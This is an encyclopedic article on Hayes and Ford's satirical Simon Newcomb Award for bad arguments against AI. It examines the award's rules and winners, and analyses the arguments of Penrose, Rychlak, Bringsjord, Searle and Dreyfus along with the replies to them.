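# The Simon Newcomb Award: Kenneth Ford and Pat Hayes's satirical prize for bad arguments against AI

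## What the award was and how winners were chosen

The Simon Newcomb Award was a satirical prize for silly published arguments against artificial intelligence. AI researchers Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford announced it in the spring of 1995 in *AI Magazine*, the quarterly of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They named four winners at the time, one more in 1996, and another in 1998.

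Hayes is a British computer scientist with an Edinburgh doctorate in automatic theorem proving. In 1969 he and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, published a paper on how a program might use formal logic to represent a changing world. He was president of the AAAI from 1991 to 1993. Ford, at the University of West Florida, had worked mostly on getting human experts' knowledge into programs, judging by the papers listed under his name in dblp, a computer-science bibliography.

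Neither man defended everything called AI. In the year of the first award, they argued in a conference talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful" that AI should not aim to build a machine that can pass for a human in conversation. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) treats that talk as evidence of a shift in how the field saw Turing's proposal. According to Science News' *mind expanding machines*, Ford expected neither "cunning robots running the world" nor machines that ponder their own existence.

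A long quarrel over whether machines could think provoked Ford and Hayes. It involved two questions. One was whether a machine will ever do the things that take intelligence in a person. The other was whether strong AI is true, meaning that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind and not merely behave as if it had one. Weak AI, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry defines it, claims only that machines do or may act intelligently. A critic can therefore be "against AI" while conceding that a computer might one day do everything a person does. The prize was open to such critics and to those who doubted that machines could ever do so much.

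In *The 1996 Simon Newcomb Award*, Ford and Hayes (1996) complained that AI was perhaps unique in the "virulence and frequency" of the attacks on it, and that most of those attacks were ridiculous to anyone with a suitable technical education. James Allen similarly complained in a 1997 AAAI keynote address, quoted in Dr. Dobb's, that people "with no technical background feel completely comfortable" commenting on AI's progress.

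Simon Newcomb (1835–1909) was a celebrated astronomer who argued against heavier-than-air flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew one. Hayes and Ford named the prize after him because they thought AI's critics were also eminent in one field and very confident in another, where their arguments convinced contemporaries but were wrong.

### The rules

Hayes and Ford (1995) wrote in *The Simon Newcomb Awards* that the ideal candidate was an eminent scientist or scholar from another field, such as a philosopher, sociologist or mathematician, who had failed to grasp a basic idea of computer science. It helped if the candidate's confidence seemed to come from ignorance of the subject, but ignorance alone earned little credit. The most credit went to arguments that used a technical point with "some, but not enough, insight".

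Anyone could submit a nomination by email. It had to include a short description of the argument, a reference to where it had appeared, and the nominee's name and affiliation. The nominee's permission was not required. The prize went to a specific argument, so one person could win several times. The same argument could win only once, unless a later version added a significant new variation. A Lifetime Achievement Award recognized whole careers. After the first batch of four, Hayes and Ford planned to give one prize a year.

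Silly arguments from inside AI could not win. Ford and Hayes joked that giving an award for every one of those would not be practical. Hayes had already criticized AI researchers in 1975, when he published a list of their nine sins. The first was to write a program that does something no program has done before, publish a paper saying so, and do nothing else.

In their guidance, Hayes and Ford wrote that the best arguments were those that a graduate student in computer science might find hilarious, and that if the silliness needed explaining, perhaps there was not enough of it. This test measures what computer scientists already agree on. The student's laughter is a decent guide when a critic has got a definition wrong, but it doesn't show whether a critic is wrong to dispute something that every computer science student learns to take for granted. The judges seem to have faced this problem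 at least once, when they disagreed over John Searle's Chinese room. Some of them doubted that an argument still causing debate after more than a decade could be truly silly.

### What could not win

Hayes and Ford also ruled out several forms of argument in advance:

- bare assertions that people have, and computers lack, some talent or property such as intuition or creativity (their own list runs on to "postmodern angst" and kindness to animals);
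- bare assertions that AI has run out of ideas or is intellectually bankrupt;
- scorn over early predictions that failed, problems that proved harder than expected, or programs that fall short of genius, especially at tasks nobody wrote them for;
- claims that successful AI would make things worse, or would lower people's status;
- appeals to intellectual authority, "especially to a continental philosopher".

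The prize excluded bare assertions. Someone who merely announces that a computer will never be creative may be right or wrong, but has given no reasoning to fault. Only attempts to prove a claim were eligible, so the winners reflect what a few people thought they could prove and are a poor sample of what people disliked or doubted about AI in the 1990s.

The award did not cover arguments that AI would have bad consequences. Anyone who fears that successful AI would make the world worse is assuming, at least for the sake of argument, that AI might succeed, whereas Newcomb's mistake was about what engineers could build. The award is therefore no evidence that Hayes and Ford thought arguments about AI's dangers were silly. They did dislike some moral criticism of AI. In 1996 they complained, in the same sentence, about articles that treated the very idea of AI as a cancer in the culture and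 articles that claimed to prove AI impossible "(yet again)". Under the 1995 rules, though, only the attempted proofs could win.

### Hubert Dreyfus's lifetime award

Read strictly, those rules excluded Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California at Berkeley, but Hayes and Ford gave him the Lifetime Achievement Award, which did not require a clear argument. They called his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* in many respects the pioneering work of the whole genre, and said it had inspired several of the other winners. But they also said that much of the book, and of its later reissue, consisted of the kind of thing they had excluded, and that they "couldn't find a really clear argument anywhere".

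Dreyfus did have a case against symbolic AI, which tried to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, reviewed work on language translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving, and found a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" (quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, 2018). He argued that this happened because skilled people mostly do not follow rules. They size up a situation and respond, much as anyone recognises a face, and what strikes them as relevant depends on a background of bodily habits, goals and culture that they do not hold in the form of sentences. Dreyfus thought symbols have meaning only against that background. If he was right, a program containing only symbols and rules lacks what makes them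 useful, and adding more rules will not supply it. Researchers who expected otherwise were assuming that the mind runs on formal rules, or at least that formal rules can capture everything the mind knows. Dreyfus complained that they treated these assumptions as axioms instead of hypotheses that their research should test.

He did not tell the field to shut down, either. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, he sorted intelligent activity into four classes and saw a role for AI research in one of them.

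Dreyfus's arguments match four of the five forms on the list of exclusions. He dwelt on failed predictions, said the field was stagnating, relied on intuition as something people have and programs lack, and drew on the continental philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Hayes and Ford may have had his books in mind when they drew up the list.

The award's rules largely screened out a serious criticism made by Dreyfus. Hayes and Ford had good reason to refuse each excluded item as a proof, since a missed forecast does not show that the thing forecast is impossible, and a quotation from Heidegger proves nothing about computers. But Dreyfus used these items together as evidence for an explanation, which had the testable consequence that AI dependent on explicit rules would keep stalling on common sense and everyday skill. That empirical claim about a method could have turned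 out false, but it could hardly be silly in the way a botched proof is, so it did not fit a prize designed for botched proofs.

A good part of the claim has held up. By the 1980s researchers in robotics and neural networks had adopted some of the same ideas, and the most successful AI systems of this century learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The AI historian Daniel Crevier judged some of Dreyfus's comments accurate and perceptive. Dreyfus was right about the rule-based method, but the title of his book is wrong if read as a verdict on computers, because neural networks are also programs running on digital computers, and they recognise faces and handle ordinary language very well.

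AI researchers had begun mocking Dreyfus thirty years before he got his award. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dismissed a third of Dreyfus's 1965 paper as gossip. Papert then arranged a chess match between Dreyfus and a program called Mac Hack, which Dreyfus lost. Joseph Weizenbaum, who disagreed with Dreyfus but thought his colleagues' behaviour childish, made a point of eating lunch with him where others could see. Relations later improved enough for Papert and Dreyfus to contribute essays to the same issue of the journal *Daedalus*, titled *Artificial Intelligence*. The award citation shares the tone of the earlier mockery. Hayes and Ford identified no particular mistake in Dreyfus's books, so the prize doesn't show whether his arguments were good.

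### Nominees, winners and dates

The first list of nominees had nine people. The four winners were Dreyfus, the Oxford mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose, the clinical psychologist Joseph Rychlak, and the philosopher John Searle. The other five were Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician; Harry Collins, a sociologist of science; Gerald Edelman, a biologist and Nobel laureate with a theory of the brain; Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist; and Maurice Wilkes. Hayes and Ford did not say which arguments these five were nominated for, but said that nomination was itself a high honour.

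Wilkes is a surprising inclusion because he knew computer science well. He designed and built EDSAC, one of the first stored-program computers, and was the second person to win the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. The later winners don't fit the profile of the ignorant outsider well either. Bringsjord, who won in 1996, works on automated reasoning, a branch of AI, and Jaron Lanier, who won in 1998, is a computer scientist known for virtual reality.

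| Year | Winner | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Hubert Dreyfus | None in particular (Lifetime Achievement Award) |
| 1995 | Roger Penrose | The Gödel argument: Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that the human mind is not an algorithm |
| 1995 | Joseph Rychlak | The exclusive-OR argument: computers rest on "either x or y, but not both" and so cannot think in opposites as people do |
| 1995 | John Searle | The Chinese room (following rules for answering in Chinese is not understanding Chinese) and the wall argument (under some description a wall is running any given program) |
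| 1996 | Selmer Bringsjord | An argument from logic against strong AI |
| 1998 | Jaron Lanier | An argument that software has no reality of its own |

The winners were supposed to get a small statue, a "Simon", in a short ceremony at "a suitable national gathering". There is no record of a ceremony or of a winner owning a Simon, so it is unknown whether anyone received one.

The dates are also a little unclear. In 1996 Ford and Hayes described the prize as annual, but no 1997 award is known. By then they had a regular humorous column in *AI Magazine*, "On the Other Hand", which began in the last issue of 1996. Ford, Hayes and Agnew (1996), in *On the other hand*, wrote that it started after somebody suggested by email that the magazine should run something lighthearted and an editor held him to it. They filled the first column with an old manuscript. The four columns of 1997 in researchr's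 contents lists for *AI Magazine* have titles such as "HAL" and "Cognitive Prostheses", and none of the titles mentions a prize. One winner, Bringsjord, did respond that year with "Strong AI Is Simply Silly", the first article in AI Magazine's *Vol. 18 No. 1* (1997).

The 1998 award came out in the column, but the official contents of AI Magazine's *Vol. 19 No. 4* (1998) list it only as "On the Other Hand (Opinion)". Its proper title, "The 1998 Simon Newcomb Award", appears in *From the journals* (1999), a round-up of tables of contents in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*. A 1997 award could also have been listed under a vague heading, which is one reason for caution about that year, though its headings were fairly specific.

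No award after 1998 is known. For 1999, researchr's contents list for *AI Magazine* has only one piece by Hayes and Ford, a reprint of Hayes's nine sins with some new jokes around it. Ford's dblp entry runs to 2017 and lists no later Newcomb award, but it also omits the 1996 one, so it is weak evidence that the awards stopped. Hayes and Ford do not seem to have announced the end of the prize.

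## Arguments from logic: Penrose, Rychlak and Bringsjord

Roger Penrose, Joseph Rychlak and Selmer Bringsjord used logic to argue against AI. Penrose's argument is by far the best known, and it rests on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### The Gödel argument

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, explicit enough that a computer could check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that every consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. He proved in his second that no such system can prove its own consistency.

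For any such system F, Gödel constructed a statement about numbers, G(F), which amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that this proof exists, and so would prove the denial of G(F). Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). That is what G(F) means, so G(F) is true.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned this against mechanism in 1961. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains, Lucas imagined a machine built to produce theorems of arithmetic. Penrose revived the idea in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. In outline:

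1. Suppose that an algorithm produces everything I can establish in mathematics. That algorithm corresponds to some formal system F.
2. F cannot prove G(F), if F is consistent.
3. I have followed Gödel's reasoning, so I can see that G(F) is true.
4. I can therefore establish something that F cannot, and so I am not F.

The problem is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that conditional too. (The second theorem holds because if F could also prove its own consistency, it could combine the two results to prove G(F).) The human has an advantage over F only if the human knows that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, pointed out that F might be as complicated as a whole brain, and that nobody should expect to be able to tell whether such a system is consistent by inspecting it. If people are consistent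 formal systems, it is unsurprising that they should be unable to establish their own system's consistency.

Hayes and Ford made a version of this objection in their 1995 award citation. They wrote that the argument works only if the speaker assumes he is consistent and mathematically omniscient, able to see the truth of any true mathematical statement. They gave Penrose some credit for making both assumptions openly. They were less kind about his grounds for assuming consistency, which were that a mathematician's consciousness makes direct contact with a Platonic world of ideas.

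They were right about consistency. The four steps don't require omniscience, because the speaker only has to see that G(F) is true, but the charge does relate to a view Gödel held. According to Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Gödel drew an either/or conclusion from his theorems: either no machine can match the human mind, or some mathematical questions are "absolutely undecidable", meaning that no human reasoning could ever settle them. Assuming that people can in principle settle every mathematical question rules out the second possibility. Penrose's conclusion then follows, but only because of that very large assumption.

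In 1998 Hayes and Ford, with Geoffrey LaForte, published a serious version of their case in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, titled "Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism". (Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation.) They argued that Penrose's key terms shift between a precise sense and a loose one, and that apparently modest claims about human abilities become paradoxical when made precise. For example, to "prove" a statement in Gödel's theorem means to derive it by the rules of one particular system, whereas a mathematician who "can prove" something may use any method that seems convincing. Gödel's theorem applies to this looser sense only if someone first defines it precisely.

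### Penrose's new argument

The 1995 citation dealt only with Penrose's 1989 book. His 1994 sequel, *Shadows of the Mind*, contains a better argument.

He began there with the cautious conclusion that human mathematicians do not discover mathematical truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Chalmers agreed. But mathematicians might still use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose tried to show that this was absurd. He argued that if F consists of axioms and rules of inference, people would recognise each axiom as true and each rule as valid, and so would know that F is sound. Chalmers replied that a simulated brain or a neural network isn't made up of axioms and rules. Logicians can construct an equivalent system that is, but its rules may be as hard to understand as the original network.

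Penrose (1996) answered Chalmers and eight other critics in the journal *Psyche*. He accepted that an algorithm of this sort was logically possible but thought it far-fetched, because it would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and skill at that would not have helped our ancestors survive. He argued that natural selection must have favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics. That is plausible, but it does not support his further claim that this ability is non-computational, since selection could equally have favoured a general-purpose learning algorithm.

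The new argument does not require inspecting F. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures every method of proof open to human beings. Those methods are sound, so F is sound. Now add the statement "I am F" to F to get a larger system, F′. Adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound, and G(F′) is true although F′ cannot prove it. But I reached G(F′) using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, which are exactly what F′ contains, so G(F′) should be provable in F′ too. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever system F may be.

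Chalmers found this argument free of the obvious flaws in the earlier ones and complained that Penrose had buried it at the back of a chapter. Penrose noted with some surprise that Chalmers was the only one of the nine critics to address it in detail. By the award's standard, a silly argument should need no explaining, so this argument is hard to call silly.

Chalmers eventually put the blame on the premise that we know ourselves to be sound. Adapting a result of the logician Martin Löb, with help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this premise leads to a contradiction without any mention of algorithms. Let B(A) mean "I believe A", where believing is the unshakeable kind that goes with a proof. Suppose a reasoner knows basic arithmetic and meets four conditions:

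- if it asserts A, it can also assert B(A);
- it knows that it draws the consequences of its beliefs: if it believes A, and believes that A implies C, then it believes C;
- it knows that if it believes A, it believes that it believes A;
- it asserts that it does not believe any contradiction.

One can use Gödel's method to construct a statement G equivalent to "I do not believe G". The reasoner can then argue: "If I believed G, I would believe that I don't believe it. I would also believe that I do believe it, so I would believe a contradiction. I don't believe contradictions, so I don't believe G. That is what G means, so G is true." Having asserted G, the reasoner can also assert that it believes G, a moment after asserting that it doesn't.

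None of this depends on the reasoner being a computer. Penrose had derived a contradiction from two assumptions, that he was a formal system and that he knew he was sound, and had rejected the first. Chalmers showed that the second leads to a contradiction by itself. He concluded that we may well be sound but can't know it unassailably.

Penrose replied that the paradox comes from letting the reasoner make assertions about anything. He limited his own argument to what he called P-sentences, which state that a particular computation never halts. Many interesting statements take this form, including G(F), since F is consistent exactly when a search through its proofs never finds a contradiction. Penrose then described an imaginary oracle that only states whether P-sentences are true or false. The oracle can privately reflect that it is always right without creating a paradox, because Chalmers's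 statement G is not a P-sentence and the oracle never has to judge it.

The oracle shows that trusting oneself need not be contradictory, but it is less clear that this saves the new argument. Neither "I am F" nor "everything I can prove is true" is a P-sentence, yet the reasoner needs both to reach G(F′). Penrose allowed such thoughts in private reasoning and barred them only from the output, so he still had to show that the private reasoning is safe. Koellner later found that the argument requires "type-free" notions of truth and provability, which can apply to statements about truth and provability themselves and which produce paradoxes when handled carelessly. He set out a formal system, DTK, for handling them, and proved Gödel's either/or in it. This result is weaker than the one Penrose wanted because it leaves open which side is true.

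### Mistakes and machine proofs

Real mathematicians make mistakes, and a system that sometimes asserts falsehoods may not be consistent, in which case Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it. Alan Turing seems to have answered the argument from Gödel's theorem this way, and so did Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, in his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*. (The star was Penrose's symbol for an unassailable statement.) One of McDermott's examples of a mathematical mistake was Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem.

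Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he was concerned with what they can perceive in principle. He granted that it might seem "not unreasonable" for mathematicians to be computational while the ideal they strive for is not. This is a large concession, because AI researchers want to build something that does mathematics as well as people do, mistakes included, and an uncomputable ideal is no obstacle if people only approximate it. Penrose still asked how a mere computation could recognise such an ideal well enough to move towards it. One answer is that it could do what people appear to do, which is check proofs, find counterexamples and listen to objections.

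He also made an argument about machines that learn. He wrote that even if nobody could understand the finished program in a robot's head, its makers would know the procedures that produced it, such as neural networks and simulated evolution. From those procedures one could in principle construct a formal system containing everything that such robots would ever assert with complete confidence. In a dialogue in *Shadows of the Mind*, a robot mathematician works this out about itself and goes mad. But engineers who know every detail of a training procedure still can't infer that the resulting system is sound, meaning that it will never be confidently wrong. Penrose's argument requires the robot to know this, so it has the same difficulty as his argument about brains.

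Since then AI has done mathematics at the highest level. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI system, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a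 P-sentence, because one can write a program that searches for a counterexample and halts only if it finds one. So an AI system has helped prove a very hard statement of exactly the kind Penrose was writing about.

A proof in Lean doesn't refute the Gödel argument. It follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules, and Penrose never denied that formal systems have difficult theorems. He claimed that people can always see a truth that the system can't prove, such as the Gödel sentence of Lean's own rules. A language model can also reason that if Lean is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, but this leaves open whether people can see a truth that the model can't.

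The proof does count against some of what Penrose expected. In 1996 he saw no reason to think that bottom-up methods such as neural networks would be a good way to reach human mathematical ability, but they have turned out to be a very good way. He also did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could talk as fluently as the one in his dialogue, which today's chatbots do easily. He might still say that Claude produces proofs without understanding them. But he also thought that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a machine that lacked understanding, so each further success leaves him with less evidence for saying it.

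### Rychlak's exclusive-or argument

In his 1991 book *Artificial Intelligence and Human Reason*, Rychlak claimed that a running program takes on the nature of the hardware, so that the two are effectively one. He also claimed that hardware relies on exclusive-or ("either x or y, but not both"). He argued that people think in opposites in a way this logic cannot capture, so no program will ever think as they do. He called this human ability "intrinsic oppositionality".

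The claim about hardware is wrong. Inclusive-or is true when at least one of its inputs is true, and exclusive-or is true when exactly one is. Boolean algebra, the logic behind digital circuits, normally uses inclusive-or. Engineers can also build inclusive-or entirely from NAND gates, standard components that output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The formula is x OR y = (x NAND x) NAND (y NAND y), and the table shows that it holds for every possible input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

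| x | y | x XOR y (exclusive) | x OR y (inclusive) | x NAND x | y NAND y | (x NAND x) NAND (y NAND y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column matches inclusive-or in every row. The two kinds of "or" differ only in the bottom row, where both inputs are true. Rychlak would have been right about a machine made only of exclusive-or gates, since no combination of them yields inclusive-or. But computers aren't built that way, and such a machine couldn't even multiply two numbers.

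Rychlak may have got this belief from George Boole, who founded this algebra in the nineteenth century and defined his addition only for classes with no members in common. Later logicians replaced it with the inclusive version. Rychlak may also have been thinking of the fact that a bit is either 0 or 1 and never both, but that describes the values a single bit can take, not how a circuit combines two statements.

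Oppositionality is a more interesting idea than the argument Rychlak built on it. One of the articles in which he repeated the argument was about the psychologist George Kelly, who held that people make sense of the world through pairs of opposites such as kind and cruel. On a charitable reading, Rychlak meant that understanding one side of such a pair includes understanding the other, so a person who thinks "I should stay" also has the thought of leaving available. A machine that merely stores "stay" as a 1 doesn't have that second thought available. A psychologist could reasonably ask whether a given program represents meanings in this way.

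The type of gate wouldn't answer that question, though, because a program needn't share the properties of the parts it runs on. A computer made of two-valued switches can store a shade of grey, or the fact that somebody both loves and resents a brother. Roughly speaking, a neuron at any moment either fires or doesn't, and nobody concludes that people can think only in yes and no. Rychlak could have objected that a circuit can compute inclusive-or without grasping it. But that objection applies equally to exclusive-or, so the difference between the two would no longer matter, and his argument would be close to Searle's complaint that following rules is not understanding. Rychlak is not known to have replied to the award.

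Hayes and Ford's mockery is easiest to defend here, because a first-year student could find the error and, unlike Penrose's argument, this one doesn't improve when restated carefully.

### Bringsjord's complaint

Bringsjord is a more surprising target, since he knows the logic well. In 2000 he also co-wrote a refutation of Penrose's Gödelian case against AI.

The evidence that Bringsjord won in 1996 comes from his own two-page reply, "Strong AI Is Simply Silly". Ford and Hayes named neither the winner nor the argument in their abstract for the award article. The prize was for an attempted disproof of strong AI, but the disproof's exact premises are unconfirmed. The issue of AI Magazine that contains the reply also has a column by Ford and Hayes at the back, called "Medical Report: Infectious Symbolophobia".

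Bringsjord made several arguments of the kind the award satirized. In his 1992 book *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, he expected AI to produce machines that would pass ever harder versions of the Turing test, but he opposed strong AI and denied that any of these machines would be a person. In *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be*, he writes that the case against machine persons rests largely on refuting the claim that persons are automata, and that it draws on free will, Gödel, introspection and Searle.

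Another argument, which he published with a colleague in 1997, is that computation is reversible and cognition isn't, so cognition isn't computation. Stated this briefly, the argument has a gap. Any computation *can* be carried out reversibly by keeping a record of every step, but ordinary computers don't keep one. When an AND gate outputs 0, for example, you can't tell from the output which of its inputs was 0. If cognition can't run backwards, it might still be a computation of this ordinary kind. Neither argument is known to be the one that won the award.

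Bringsjord wrote his reply as a winner's complaint. If strong AI is simply silly, as his title says, perhaps he deserved a prize for taking the trouble to disprove it. But disproving a silly thesis is useful if people hold it, and people did hold strong AI, including some readers of *AI Magazine*.

This is a good joke and a fair point about why someone might bother to write such a proof. But it doesn't show that the proof works, which Ford and Hayes had denied. They also didn't think that strong AI was silly, so they had no reason to accept the complaint's premise. The title also overstates the case, because a thesis that takes a technical argument to refute is not *simply* silly.

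Bringsjord has kept looking for a proof. He describes "The Modal Argument for Hypercomputing Minds", a paper in *Theoretical Computer Science* listed on his website, as a warm-up for a forthcoming book on whether AI will match human intelligence. Hypercomputation is information processing that no ordinary computer could do, however much time and memory it had. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, drafted the opposing case in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), for a debate book in which Bringsjord was to argue "No". Rapaport agreed with him that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition uncomputable. Turing gave such an argument for the halting problem in 1936, when he showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Computer scientists accept his argument, but no argument about the mind has won that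 kind of agreement.

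## Arguments that software is not real: Searle and Lanier

John Searle and Jaron Lanier asked what it means to run a program at all, rather than looking for a task that programs can't do. In his Chinese room argument, Searle grants that a computer runs its program but denies that this gives it any understanding. In his wall argument, he adds that a thing runs a program only when an observer interprets it that way. Lanier reaches much the same conclusion using the example of a rainstorm.

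### The Chinese room

Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980 and retold it in Scientific American in 1990. He knows no Chinese, but he imagines sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a book of rules, in English, for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass out symbols that they read as answers worthy of a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, though he has done what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

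Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, stated the underlying principle in terms of syntax (the form of symbols) and semantics (their meaning). He argued that a program by itself is not a mind, because thoughts have meanings and a program manipulates symbols only according to their form, which alone doesn't supply meaning.

The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one component, like the processor in a computer. The whole system of man, rule book and symbols might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

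But a man who has memorised the rules might have two systems in one head, much as one computer can run two programs at once. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, made a similar point about the original room. The man's brain and the marks on paper have different causal organisations, so he thought we should expect two minds. When the man says he understands nothing, he speaks only for the first. This blocks Searle's inference, but it doesn't show that the second system understands anything. To get a second mind, Chalmers has to assume that the right causal organisation is enough for a mind, which Searle denies.

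Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, collected verdicts on Searle's Chinese room argument. Rapaport said it rivaled the Turing test as a touchstone for thinking about the foundations of AI. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it "sophistry", and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called it a "religious diatribe against AI", a view Hauser shared.

Some people doubted that an argument as widely debated as Searle's Chinese room could be silly. The answer among the prize's judges was that familiarity had dulled people's sense of its silliness. Hayes and Ford left that dispute unresolved and said that the wall argument had secured Searle's place anyway. The doubters had a point, because although the systems reply takes a minute to learn, nobody has shown that the whole system understands Chinese.

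### The wall argument

In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle argued from two premises:

1. Any object at all is a digital computer under some description.
2. Take any program and any object that is complex enough. Under some description, the object is running that program.

His example was the wall behind him, which he said was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. In 1990 he had put the second premise more weakly, saying that for each program there is *some* complex enough object that runs it. But he also said then that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs, so the two versions differ less than they seem to.

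Searle's argument began with what computers are made of. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. A computer only needs states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s. These could be states of voltages, cogs, water pipes, or an elaborate arrangement of cats, mice and cheese, an example he borrowed from the philosopher Ned Block. Searle thought that anything has such states if you are willing to assign the numbers. He concluded that programs exist only relative to an observer, so nobody could discover that the brain is a computer in the way that people discovered that the heart pumps blood.

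The philosopher Hilary Putnam had worked out a more detailed argument of this kind in 1988. Suppose a program only alternates between two states, A and B. A wall's molecules never stop moving, so over four minutes the wall passes through four different physical states, s1 to s4. We can label s1 and s3 "A", and s2 and s4 "B".

| Minute | Physical state of the wall | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A |
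| 2 | s2 | B |
| 3 | s3 | A |
| 4 | s4 | B |

The labelled wall goes through the sequence A, B, A, B, as the program requires. We can match a longer run or a different program just by adding or changing labels.

The standard answer is that these labels describe a single run, and implementation, the relation between a program and the physical system that runs it, requires more than that. Chalmers required that whenever the system is in a state labelled A, it *would* go on to the right next state, even in circumstances that never arose. If a lorry had driven past during the second minute, the wall might have entered a state with no label, and the alternation would have broken down. Or suppose the program also has a rule that if someone presses a key during A, it stays in A. Nobody pressed a key in those four minutes, so nothing in the wall corresponds to that rule, and WordStar consists largely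 of such rules.

Chalmers went on to show that this answer is right but incomplete. If a rock has a clock (a part that passes reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it), each dial setting provides a new series of clock states to label, which leaves plenty to match with program states that never came up. Such a rock implements *every* program that takes no input, and Chalmers thought that most physical objects contain parts that would serve as a clock and a dial. He accepted this result, saying that a program without input runs along a fixed track like a wind-up toy and is the wrong sort of thing to describe a mind.

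Adding input makes the trick harder but not impossible. If a device that always outputs 0 is given a dial and a record of every input so far, the same kind of labelling makes it implement a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Chalmers found that hard to believe, and attributed the result to treating each state of the machine as a single unit. Real computers and brains have parts that affect one another. So he required the program's state to have several components, each matching a separate region of the physical system, with every region changing in response to the others as the program specifies.

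Faking this with labels would require every part to carry a record of what all the parts were doing one step earlier. With three parts, the record triples in size at each step. After 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original size, which is too large for any wall to hold.

Chalmers admitted that an impossibly large system would still pass his test when it ought to fail, and he left finding a condition to exclude it as an open problem. He also granted that computation depends on observers in a weak sense. One machine implements many programs at once, and we choose which of them to talk about, but whether it implements a given program doesn't depend on us.

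### What Searle's defenders say

Searle anticipated part of this in 1990, when he wrote that a tighter definition of computation, requiring causal relations among a program's states, could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. He thought this wouldn't help, because the syntax would still depend on somebody's interpretation.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend that position against newer theories on which computation is a property of physical mechanisms. They argue that someone still has to decide where the system ends, which physical differences count as different states, and how those states correspond to the program. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) grants that symbols assigned from outside depend on an observer, but replies that a state inside a mechanism is defined by its causal role. The next gate responds to a high voltage in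 the same way whether an engineer calls it 1 or 0. That reply seems right. Someone still has to choose the system's boundary, but the same is true of a mountain, which exists outside people's minds.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) accepted for the sake of argument that labels capture only one run of a program, but argued that one run should be enough for consciousness. His example is a robot that looks steadily at a red square and whose program is assumed to give it an experience of red. Deleting, one at a time, the branches that the program never uses while the square stays red doesn't change the robot's behaviour. Once they are all gone, the program runs through a fixed sequence of states, which a simple counter such as a car's milometer could match with suitable labels. If the experience disappeared along the way, then deleting unused code removed it, which Bishop found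 implausible. He concluded that if the first robot is conscious, the counter is too.

Chalmers objected that the last robot no longer responds to input. Bishop answered that a broken camera link could freeze the image of a red square inside the first robot and make it just as unresponsive, and he thought this couldn't change its experience. But unlike the last robot, the one with the broken link would still react if something altered the frozen image, so its program is intact. Chalmers had already said much the same about a person who can't see, hear or move, whose brain would still respond if something stimulated it.

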